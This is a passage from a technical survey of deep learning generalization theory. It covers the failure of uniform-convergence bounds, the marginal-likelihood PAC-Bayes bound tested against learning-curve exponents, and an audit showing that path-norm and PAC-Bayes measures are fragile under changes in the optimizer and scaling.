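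The weight norm in this example grows as $\sqrt n$ while the margin stays about constant. A standard norm-based bound, proportional to the norm divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt n$, therefore stays about the same as the training set grows. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but the theorem shows that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the trained classifier.

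### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter extended the result from a hand-made linear problem to a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples, with batches of 64, test error fell as about $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points again had the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them, even when there were 60,000.

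Plots of the network's decision boundary show why. Near a random test point the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should, but near a training point it bulges outward and takes in the nearest part of the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD in general finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations around the training data. These fluctuations hardly affect test error, but they ruin any bound that must hold for every model and every sample at once. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) analyses the same data, with any two radii and any proportion of the two classes, and also finds that bounds based on uniform convergence are vacuous there.

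The error in this experiment followed the classical exponent of ½, so uniform convergence can fail without an unusual exponent. The two-sphere result does not explain why the norm-based bounds had the wrong slope on MNIST. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that the two findings are linked, and support this by showing that norms also grow with $n$ in their constructed examples.

### One-sided bounds, regularization and learnability

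In both constructions the model does well on new data and badly on a particular sample. Someone who wants a guarantee on test error worries about the opposite case, low training error and high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error exceeds training error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds.

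Test error minus training error can't exceed the test error, so if every model in the class has a test error of at most one in a thousand, a one-sided bound of one in a thousand on this difference holds automatically. But this guarantee is circular, because one has to know that the models generalize before defining the class. Nagarajan and Kolter add that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples, and that making the existing tools purely one-sided is not trivial.

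The theorem also doesn't cover explicit regularization. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with a penalty such as weight decay, and Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the disclaimer. This limit matters because many practical networks use weight decay, although networks also generalize without weight decay.

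*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one data distribution, even though, by a classical theorem, a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. The two are consistent because learnability requires success on every possible distribution.

### Defences of uniform convergence

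NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One called the results important, and another called the claim in the title original but not correct. The most constructive responses to the paper accept the theorem and look for a different object to which uniform convergence applies.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replace the trained model $\hat h$ with a surrogate $Q$ that resembles it but belongs to a better-behaved class. Writing $L_D$ for test error and $L_S$ for training error, they split the expected gap into three parts:

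$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_D(\hat h)-L_S(\hat h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L_D(\hat h)-L_D(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_S(Q)-L_S(\hat h)\big].$$

Only the middle part, the gap between the surrogate's test and training errors, needs uniform convergence. For minimum-norm regression, the surrogate is the model that training on noiseless labels would have produced. In the worked example with isotropic features, this surrogate is $P\beta_*$, the part of the true coefficients that the training inputs reveal. With twice as many features as examples, signal strength 1 and noise variance 0.25, the fitted model has a squared test error of 1.0 and a training error of 0. The test error is the sum of 0.25 from the noise that the model has absorbed, 0.5 from the surrogate's gap, and 0.25 from the surrogate's training error.

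The middle part stays at 0.5 in this example as long as the ratio of features to examples is fixed. It vanishes under the condition that Bartlett and colleagues call benign, which roughly requires a few strong directions in the data and a very long tail of weak ones. Negrea and colleagues first claimed their result under a slightly weaker condition, and corrected the condition after Alexander Tsigler found an error.

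Negrea and colleagues also confirm the negative result for regression. If a class contains the fitted model with probability above two-thirds, the largest two-sided gap in the class has an expected value above $1.5\sigma^2$ in the limit, while the true gap tends to $\sigma^2$ in the benign case. For a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they show that discarding a few bits of information about the training data turns the learned classifier into a surrogate with a vanishing uniform bound. The resulting bounds on test error show a form of double descent. But uniform convergence explains only part of the gap in this approach, and each new problem requires a suitable surrogate. The paper does not offer one for trained deep networks.

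*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restricts uniform convergence to models that fit the given training set exactly, which excludes any model that fails on the whole sample. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the paper bounds the test error of all such models in a class by the class's Gaussian width, a measure of how far the class extends in a random direction. With a limit on the Euclidean norm, the bound recovers the benign overfitting result for the minimum-norm solution.

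In the worked example, the norm-based capacity per training example, $\gamma N$, exceeds the test error by exactly $r^2/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10$, the capacity is 1.28 and the test error is 1.18. Although the two are close, the capacity is above 1.25, the error from always predicting zero, so it does not show that the model has learned anything.

These defences cover linear regression and constructed examples. None of them gives a bound for a trained deep network that falls with $n$ at the measured rate.

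### The 2026 debate on LessWrong

In 2026 the dispute resumed on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained with SGD. The paper in the title is the random-label study by Zhang and colleagues, though LawrenceC admits that "killed" is an exaggeration. LawrenceC went on to treat Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as another severe blow.

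A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* replied that theorists already consider VC dimension largely defunct for interesting data, and that newer theories use other notions of generalization. For instance, theories of infinitely wide networks reproduce generalization on MNIST using properties of the data's spectrum. This fits a result of Bahri and colleagues for linear models, in which the $i$-th eigenvalue of the data's kernel falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the test loss with $n$ training examples falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. LawrenceC answered that a theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear insight that learning theory lacked before 2019, and otherwise deserves scepticism until it has interesting empirical results.

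Within days, LawrenceC partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, crediting work on infinitely wide networks with cumulative progress, including a method for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones. LawrenceC still calls the two negative results "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence and the older PAC-Bayes approaches, and argues that the work on wide networks addresses very different questions.

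That verdict is fair for the norm-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested, though the worst behaviour appeared at a batch size of 1. It does not apply to every bound, since the marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis follows measured learning-curve exponents.

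## The marginal-likelihood bound tested on learning-curve exponents

A bound of the form $C/n$ falls at the same rate as a test error of $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ only if its capacity $C$ grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$. Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed a capacity term that grows at this rate whenever the learning curve is a power law. The term is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a random network fits the training set. They compared the slope of the resulting bound with the slopes of measured learning curves for 19 architectures.

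### Seven requirements for a theory of generalization

Valle-Pérez and Louis first listed what a theory that predicts test error should achieve:

| Requirement | What the prediction should do |
|---|---|
| Data complexity | Rise when the data get harder, for example from MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, or from correct to corrupted labels |
| Training-set size | Fall with $n$ as the measured error does |
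| Architecture | Reflect differences between architectures, and hardly change with the number of parameters once a network is large |
| Optimizer | Reflect the effects of the training algorithm, batch size and learning rate |
| Tightness | Stay below 100 per cent and close to the true error |
| Computability | Take a practical amount of computation |
| Rigour | Come with a theorem whose assumptions hold where one applies it |

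The requirement on training-set size comes from learning curves, as does part of the requirement on data complexity, because learning-curve exponents differ between datasets. The requirement on architecture includes the weak dependence of test error on parameter count, for which Valle-Pérez and Louis cite the double-descent papers by Belkin et al. and Nakkiran et al. The parameter-count part covers only large networks, so a theory could meet it without reproducing the test-error peak.

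They judge the VC bound to be rigorous and easy to approximate, but to fail the other five requirements. Their explanation for its wrong slope comes from Bousquet and co-authors. The bound has to hold for the worst possible dataset at each $n$, and the worst dataset can change with $n$. Suppose dataset $k$ has the learning curve $\frac1k e^{-n/k}$. Each curve falls exponentially, but the largest error across datasets at each $n$ is $1/(en)$, which falls only as $1/n$.

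### The bound, step by step

The marginal-likelihood bound starts from a prior over functions, where each function $h$ labels every possible input. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability that a network computes $h$ when its weights are drawn at random from the distribution that initializes training. Let $C(S)$ be the set of functions that make no errors on the training set $S$. Its total probability, $P(C(S))$, is the marginal likelihood. Drawing random networks until one fits $S$ samples from the posterior, $Q(h) = P(h)/P(C(S))$ for $h$ in $C(S)$.

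The theorem covers problems with two classes and $n$ training examples that the prior can fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, and at least $1-\gamma$ over functions drawn from $Q$, the test error $\varepsilon(h)$ satisfies

$$-\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(h)\big) \;<\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(C(S))} + \ln n + \ln\frac1\delta + \ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}.$$

For a random network that fits 1,000 labels with probability $e^{-100}$, the logarithmic terms raise the bound from 9.5 to 10.7 per cent when $\delta=\gamma=0.05$.

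The proof uses the fact that a function with test error $\varepsilon$ labels $n$ random examples correctly with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so a bad function rarely fits a large training set. For most training sets, the bad functions that do fit have a small total prior probability $a$. Their share among all functions that fit is at most $a/P(C(S))$. Setting $a = \gamma P(C(S))$ keeps this share at or below $\gamma$ and adds the term $\ln\frac{1}{P(C(S))}$ to the bound.

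Unlike capacity computed from the architecture alone, the bound depends on the labels. If the prior gave every labelling of 1,000 examples the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, the bound would be 51 per cent, about the error rate of random guessing. For the same architecture, true labels with a marginal likelihood of $e^{-100}$ would give a bound of 10.7 per cent. The theorem also avoids the obstacle that Nagarajan and Kolter found for uniform convergence, because it bounds the error only from above, and only for functions that fit the given training set.

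Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use distributions over weights, often a normal distribution around the trained solution. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between the weight distributions that produce them. The weight divergence can be much larger. For example, reordering the 1,024 units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has 1,024! copies. If the copies don't overlap, a posterior around a single copy has a divergence about 6,080 larger than a posterior spread evenly over all of them. With 10,000 training examples, that adds 0.6 to the capacity per example.

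### Why the exponents should agree

The marginal likelihood can be built up one example at a time. Let $P_e(n)$ be the probability that a function drawn from the posterior after $n$ examples mislabels the next one. Then $P(S_{n+1}) = P(S_n)\,(1-P_e(n))$, where $P(S_n)$ is the marginal likelihood of the first $n$ examples. Taking logarithms and adding up gives

$$-\ln P(S_n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} -\ln\big(1-P_e(i)\big) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\varepsilon(i),$$

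where $\varepsilon(i)$ is the average test error after $i$ examples. The approximation is good when the errors are small. If $\varepsilon(i) = b\,i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the sum grows as $\frac{b}{1-\alpha}n^{1-\alpha}$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{bound} \approx \frac{\varepsilon(n)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The capacity is thus a running total of past errors, and the bound is their average. Averaging a power law leaves its exponent unchanged, so the bound and the error are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. At large $n$, the bound is twice the error when $\alpha = 0.5$ and a third higher than the error when $\alpha = 0.25$.

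The theorem assumes a power-law learning curve and a ceiling below 1 on $P_e$ for every training set. The exact factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ also requires the variance of $P_e$ to shrink faster than its mean. This condition fails if the posterior is confidently wrong about a few inputs. A mistake made with 99 per cent confidence adds 4.6 to the capacity, not 0.99, so the factor can be larger, though the exponent stays the same. Valle-Pérez and Louis call the bound asymptotically optimal up to a constant, because the average of any valid upper bound must be at least the average error.

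The power-law assumption is plausible for these learners. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) reports essentially the same exponents for regression and classification, with either of two common kernels.

However, this theorem concerns the error of networks sampled from the posterior, not of networks trained with SGD or Adam. The argument holds for any prior, even one unrelated to neural networks, and guarantees that the bound has the same slope as the learning curve of functions sampled from the corresponding posterior. Whether trained networks also have this slope must be tested experimentally.

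The running total also means that the bound explains less than its form suggests. The bound needs no test labels, but each training label tests the functions that fit the examples before it, much as in cross-validation. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite Fong and Holmes's proof that marginal likelihood and cross-validation are formally equivalent. The bound therefore estimates a learner's error from how well it predicts each training label given the earlier examples, which depends on how well the prior suits the data.

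### Estimating the probability with a Gaussian process

Valle-Pérez and Louis use the limit of infinite width because sampling networks until one fits would take about $10^{43}$ draws at a probability of $e^{-100}$. In this limit, the outputs of a random network on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. A kernel $K(x,x')$, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, determines the distribution. To estimate the kernel, they run the training inputs through random networks, one for every ten training examples, and average the products of the activations in the last hidden layer.

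The marginal likelihood is then the probability that the normal outputs have the correct sign on every training example. If the outputs for two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, both outputs are positive with probability 0.43, and the first is positive and the second negative with probability 0.07. A dataset in which similar inputs share a label therefore has a higher marginal likelihood than one in which they don't.

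No formula gives the marginal likelihood for thousands of inputs, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use expectation propagation, which approximates the effect of each label with a normal distribution. This approximation seems to introduce a systematic error that follows a power law, and such an error changes the slope on logarithmic axes. Computation time grows as $n^3$, so it increases eightfold when the training set doubles. Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples.

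### Bound exponents against measured exponents

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, ranging from fully connected networks to ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNetV2. They used five image datasets, the handwritten-character sets MNIST, EMNIST and KMNIST as well as Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They merged the classes of each dataset into two groups to suit the theorem, so their exponents are not directly comparable with those for ten classes. For the learning curves, they trained networks with Adam until the training error first reached zero, usually averaging over eight random initializations and training samples.

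On logarithmic axes, the bound ran roughly parallel to the test error for each architecture, though its height varied between architectures. It reproduced a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples for a fully connected network on EMNIST, but such detailed agreement was rare elsewhere.

They estimated the bound's exponent in two ways. The first fits a straight line to the bound on logarithmic axes. The second inverts the theorem, using the ratio of the bound to the measured test error. For example, a bound of 30 per cent and an error of 20 per cent give a ratio of 1.5 and an exponent of $1 - 1/1.5 = 0.33$. The second method needs only one training-set size, but because it uses the test error, it does not predict the exponent from training data alone. Both estimates correlated well with the measured exponents.

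The bound predicts the order of the exponents better than their values. Exponents from the straight-line fits deviated from the measured ones, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute to expectation propagation. They consider the correlation more meaningful than the exact values because fitted exponents are sensitive to the fitting method. The measured exponents also cluster by dataset, so the 95 combinations of architecture and dataset provide less evidence than 95 independent results would. A quantity that ranked the five datasets correctly but did not distinguish between architectures would also correlate well with the measured exponents.

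Fully connected networks provide the best evidence that the bound does more than rank datasets. On MNIST and KMNIST, their learning-curve exponents differed clearly from those of the other architectures, and so did the exponents predicted by the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis have no explanation for this difference. On CIFAR-10, the learning curves departed from a power law with batches of 32 images, but with batches of 256 they followed one more closely and agreed better with the bound.

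Other tests held the training-set size fixed:

- With 10,000 examples, the bound rose with the share of corrupted labels and kept three datasets in the right order.
- With 1,000 KMNIST images, it correctly ranked a convolutional network with average pooling ahead of one with max pooling, and both ahead of one without pooling.
- With 10,000 MNIST images, it closely followed the effect of adding layers.
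- With 15,000 examples, it correlated with test error across the modern architectures on each dataset. Fully connected and plain convolutional networks had more extreme errors, which it sometimes missed.

The correlation across architectures disappeared when the training sets were too small. Valle-Pérez and Louis conclude that the bound meets their requirements on data complexity, training-set size, architecture and tightness. They consider its computability and rigour promising but unsettled, and accept that it fails the requirement on optimizers.

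### Width, optimizers and the double-descent peak

The bound does not depend on width, because the Gaussian process used to calculate it describes infinitely wide networks. It therefore stays constant in a width sweep, whether or not the test error peaks. This agrees with the weak dependence of error on size in large networks, but it means the bound cannot predict the peak.

Computing the marginal likelihood at finite width might change that, and Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest it as future work. Even then, the theorem could describe the test error only past the peak. A network too small to fit its training set has a marginal likelihood of zero, so the bound is 100 per cent throughout the first descent. Just past the threshold, few weight settings fit the data, so the bound would be high. It might then fall with further width, as the test error does.

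The bound has a different problem when error peaks at some training-set size. Because the bound is roughly an average of past errors, it rises only while the current error is above that average, so a sharp peak in the error would appear later and flatter in the bound. The theorem about exponents doesn't apply to such a curve, which isn't a power law.

The calculation also leaves out the optimizer. On CIFAR-10, batch sizes of 32 and 256 gave learning curves of different shapes, but the bound is the same for both. Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on evidence from Mingard and co-authors that SGD finds functions with probabilities close to those of the posterior.

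The theorem can allow for some difference between training and sampling from the posterior. If training is at most $k$ times as likely as the posterior to produce any given function, replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma/k$ restores the guarantee and adds only $\ln k$ to the numerator. With 1,000 examples and $k = 22{,}000$, the bound rises by about one percentage point. However, nobody has proved that such a $k$ exists for SGD.

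The bound also applies only when data are the bottleneck. Scaling laws for language models describe the effects of model size and training time as well, which a theory of infinitely large networks trained to zero error does not model.

### Feature learning can change the exponent

A Gaussian process has fixed features, but training can change the features of a finite network. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) describes a network as a feature map followed by a linear last layer. In its toy example, a four-layer network learned a step function, and by the end of training a single feature matched the whole target. A model with fixed features has to build the step by combining functions determined by its random weights.

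*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contains a case where feature learning changes the exponent in a known way. In the stripe model, the label depends on only one of the $d$ input directions. When training barely changes the features, the network acts as a kernel method, and the predicted exponent is

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{d}{3d-2}.$$

A network that learns features compresses the directions that don't matter. If compression is the main effect, the exponent becomes

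$$\beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{2d-1}{3d-2}.$$

For $d=10$ the exponents are 0.36 without feature learning and 0.68 with it, so a hundred times more data divides the error by 5 and by 23, respectively. A bound that followed the slower curve would lie above the error with feature learning and so still be valid, but its ratio to that error would more than quadruple over that range.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the difference between networks and kernels on three tasks. They define the feature-learning gap at $n$ examples as

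$$\Delta(n) = \text{error of the kernel predictor} - \text{error of the trained network}.$$

The kernel here is the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. It differs from the kernel behind the marginal-likelihood bound, but both have fixed features. The two artificial tasks were staircase functions, which add up products that each build on earlier ones, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and multi-index functions, which depend on only a few directions of the input. On both tasks, networks beat the kernel by orders of magnitude once they had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel scaled similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

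Göring and colleagues found that existing measures of how much the features changed don't track test error, so these measures don't offer a way to correct the kernel prediction. On CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel was similar for true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions, the change differed until they rescaled the network's output, which removed the difference but hardly affected the test error. The amount of feature learning therefore does not indicate whether the learned features are good.

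### The trained network or its kernel limit

Zhang and Louis, who use the bound as a reference in their audit of other measures, consider the objection that the bound may measure only the performance of the underlying Gaussian process. They accept that how and why finite networks outperform their infinite-width limits is one of the most important open questions. They defend the bound as a calibration tool and recommend repeating the comparison wherever the Gaussian process is clearly a poor model of the network, such as under heavy data augmentation.

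The existing experiments can't settle the objection, because when two learners have similar learning curves, a bound that follows one will follow the other. Zhang and Louis note that Gaussian processes closely match deep networks on their datasets, which Valle-Pérez and Louis also used. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Göring and colleagues, the kernel and the network only begin to differ at about 10,000 examples, and many of the tests of the bound used 10,000 or 15,000.

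The match still shows that, on these datasets, the architecture's prior and the data are enough to produce roughly the right slope without feature learning or the optimizer. Trained networks may reach that slope for a different reason. The objection is decisive for data like the stripe model, where a fixed kernel has the wrong exponent.

A harder test would compute the bound for a ResNet and a plain convolutional network on the same ten-class task, CIFAR-10. D'Amico and colleagues found that the exponent there was more than twice as large for the ResNet, a difference that no property of the dataset alone can explain and that the bound would have to reproduce. Another test would replace the random network's kernel with that of a trained network, which includes the learned features. The theorem requires a prior chosen without seeing the examples used to evaluate the bound, so one would have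 to learn the features on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

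## Path norms, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds under small changes in training

The marginal-likelihood bound ignores the trained weights, so it has the same value for every optimizer. Most other measures of generalization are post-training measures, computed from the weights of a finished network. Zhang and Louis tested whether such measures follow the test error when training settings change. They call a measure fragile if a change that barely affects test error alters the measure's size, trend or slope. Their audit, published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, covers norms, margins, PAC-Bayes measures and compression bounds.

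### The path norm on a learning curve

Many researchers consider the path norm the best norm-based measure for ReLU networks, and it did comparatively well in both large ranking studies. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by the number of training examples $n$ and takes the square root:

$$C_{\text{path}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_{w^2}(\mathbf{1})_i}.$$

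For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit has input weights 1 and 2 and output weight 2, and the second has input weights 3 and 0 and output weight 1. If every weight is squared and both inputs are set to 1, the hidden units output $1+4=5$ and $9+0=9$, and the network outputs $4\cdot5+1\cdot9=29$. The weight products along the four paths from input to output are 2, 4, 3 and 0, and their squares also add up to 29. With 100 training examples, the path norm is $\sqrt{29/100}\approx0.54$.

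Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the product of the weights along each path unchanged, so the rescaling objection to flatness doesn't apply to the path norm. But doubling the output weights doubles the path norm without changing any classification, so Zhang and Louis also divided the path norm by the margin.

They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images without early stopping. Test error differed little between the three training recipes, but the path norm did not behave the same way in any two of them:

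| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near $10^5$ and falls roughly as a power law |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

A tenfold change in the learning rate is large, but its effect on test error is small. In the last row, a 10,000-fold drop over a 500-fold increase in data gives an average slope of about −1.5 on logarithmic axes, much steeper than the learning curves of deep networks. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ accounts for only a 22-fold drop, so the path norm before this division must have shrunk about 450-fold. Dividing by the margin did not remove the differences between recipes.

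The curves for other norms also changed shape. For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST, the distance from the initial weights followed a U-shaped curve with Adam but fell almost in a straight line with SGD, although the learning rate was the same and accuracy was similar.

The path norm also drifted during training. With SGD, ResNet-50 classified all its training images correctly by epoch 27, and its path norm then declined slowly from about 500. With Adam at 0.01, it didn't classify them all correctly until epoch 114, while its path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising. A plausible cause is that raising the scores for the correct classes still lowers the usual classification loss after every training image is classified correctly. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth and SGD with momentum restrains it.

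They hold that a valid measure should not drift indefinitely after training error reaches zero. That rule is too strict for double descent over training time, because test error can fall long after the network has fitted its data. Drift counts against a measure only if test error has levelled off, as it roughly had in these runs.

### Norms that grow or level off in linear regression

In linear regression, one can calculate how the training method changes a norm's trend. The $\ell_p$ norm of a weight vector is $\|w\|_p = (\sum_i |w_i|^p)^{1/p}$, so $p=2$ gives its ordinary length. Suppose there are more features than examples, and training returns the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm for some $p$ between 1 and 2. Values of $p$ near 1 favour solutions with a few large weights.

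Zhang's thesis derives formulas for how the other norms of this solution scale with the amount of data $n$. Zhang and Louis state the resulting rule for the $\ell_r$ norm, which keeps growing with $n$ if $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off if $r > 2(p-1)$.

The threshold appears in a simple case with $\kappa n$ independent standard normal features, where $\kappa$ is fixed and above 1. The label equals the first feature, without noise.

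1. The minimum-$\ell_p$ fit gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to its total product with the labels, raised to the power $1/(p-1)$.
2. Over $n$ examples, this total is about $n$ for the relevant feature. For an irrelevant one, positive and negative products mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt n$.
3. For large $n$ the relevant weight is close to 1, so an irrelevant weight is about $(\sqrt n/n)^{1/(p-1)} = n^{-1/(2(p-1))}$.
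4. There are about $\kappa n$ irrelevant weights, so their $\ell_r$ norm is proportional to

$$n^{\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}}.$$

The exponent is positive exactly when $r<2(p-1)$. When the exponent is negative, the irrelevant weights shrink toward zero and the norm of the whole solution levels off near 1. For $p=1.75$ the threshold is 1.5, so the $\ell_1$ norm grows as $n^{1/3}$, or tenfold for a thousand times more data. For $p=1.25$ the threshold is 0.5, so the $\ell_1$ norm levels off. The learning curve of the same norm on the same data therefore depends on which solution training reaches.

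This calculation leaves out label noise, which the irrelevant weights would also have to fit. It also assumes that the number of features grows with the data. If that number were fixed, the irrelevant weights would shrink as $n$ grows for any $r$, once the relevant feature dominates. Zhang and Louis suggest that changing the optimizer or learning rate shifts the inductive bias of ResNet-50 in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because the path norm of a 50-layer network is not an $\ell_r$ norm of a linear model.

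### Larger weights, same function

Two networks with equal test error may still compute different functions, so a measure that gives them different values could reflect a real difference. Zhang and Louis ruled this out with a test in which the weights grow but the function stays the same. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, which cancels any constant factor in the weights before them. In a scale-invariant network, this cancellation applies to all the trained weights $\theta$ together, so $f(c\theta)=f(\theta)$ for every positive $c$.

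The gradient of the loss at $c\theta$ is then $1/c$ times the gradient at $\theta$. To follow the same course with weights $c$ times as large, each step has to be $c$ times as long although the gradient is $c$ times smaller, so the learning rate must be $c^2$ times as large. Extending earlier work by Li and Arora, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a constant learning rate $\eta_0$, momentum and weight decay has a twin with learning rate

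$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1}$$

at step $t$ and a matching schedule for weight decay. The twin's weights are $\tilde\theta_t=\alpha^{-t}\theta_t$, where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, and the two networks compute the same function at every step. With momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.0005, $\alpha$ can be 0.9995. After 10,000 steps the twin's weights are about 150 times as large.

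In the experiment, a fully connected network with normalization after each hidden layer learned to classify MNIST digits. As the learning rate grew faster, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed. The path norm stays the same when a scaling factor moves from one layer to the next, but it still includes scaling factors that normalization cancels.

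This is more convincing evidence against the measures than the comparisons between optimizers, because the two runs behave identically. It is also the easiest failure to fix, since rescaling each layer's weights to a fixed length before computing a measure would give both runs the same value.

### A score for instability

To compare many measures at once, Zhang and Louis defined the conditional measure spread. It is the typical difference in a measure $C$ between two runs, $r$ and $s$, whose test errors $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_s$ differ by at most $\delta$:

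$$\mathrm{CMS}_\delta(C) = \operatorname{median}_{|\varepsilon_r-\varepsilon_s|\le\delta}\;\big|\ln C_r - \ln C_s\big|.$$

A score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between equally good networks. A second score is the spread among runs with different settings minus the spread among runs that differ only in their random seed.

They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds give 224 runs for each combination of architecture and dataset. With $\delta$ at one percentage point, the median scores were:

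| Measure | Score | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight's size | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, standard version | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initial weights | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about $10^{28}$ |

Subtracting the variation between seeds leaves the path norm's score at 1.08, so nearly all of its spread comes from the settings. Parameter count gets a perfect score but is still a poor measure, and Zhang and Louis present stability as necessary but not sufficient.

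The score also depends on how the measure is written. Taking the fiftieth root of a measure divides its score by 50 without changing how it ranks networks. If the spectral norm of each of 50 layers differed by a factor of three, their product would differ by a factor of $3^{50}$, giving a score of 55. The product of spectral norms has a score of 54 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so this score reflects the depth of the networks as well as instability.

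### One PAC-Bayes curve for three datasets

The standard PAC-Bayes measure computed from the weights is

$$C_{\text{PB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac n\delta+10},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise that the bound adds to each weight and $\delta$ is its failure probability. A flat minimum allows a larger $\sigma$ and so gives a lower value. For ResNet-50 trained with Adam on 10,000 MNIST images, the measure is about 4.5. That is vacuous as a bound on an error rate, so only its changes could be informative.

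Zhang and Louis kept the architecture and training settings fixed and computed the PAC-Bayes measure for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at increasing training-set sizes. Test error was lowest and fell fastest on MNIST, and was highest and fell most slowly on CIFAR-10, but the PAC-Bayes curves for the three datasets were nearly identical with both Adam and SGD. The large ranking study by Jiang and colleagues could not have shown this, because it scored measures by comparing networks trained with different settings on the same dataset.

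The factor $1/\sqrt n$ is the same for every dataset, so the measure can match different learning-curve exponents only if $\|w\|_2/\sigma$ grows with $n$ at a different rate on each dataset. In these experiments it evidently did not.

Zhang and Louis found a cruder failure when they scrambled the pixels of the training and test images independently. The scrambling destroys nearly everything a network could learn about the test set. The task has two classes, so guessing gives an error of 50 per cent.

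| ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images | Test error | Path norm | Standard PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels, SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Scrambled pixels, SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 |
| Original pixels, Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Scrambled pixels, Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 |

With either optimizer, both measures are lower for the networks that perform barely better than chance. In a fully connected network, however, the PAC-Bayes measure rose after scrambling, from about 1.5 to 2.2 with SGD, so the failure does not occur in every network. The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis rose from 10 to 50 per cent for ResNet-50.

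### Compression bounds

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a simple version of a compression bound, whose capacity is the length of a code for the trained network. If a compressed network takes $\ell$ bits to store, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln2+2\ln\ell+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

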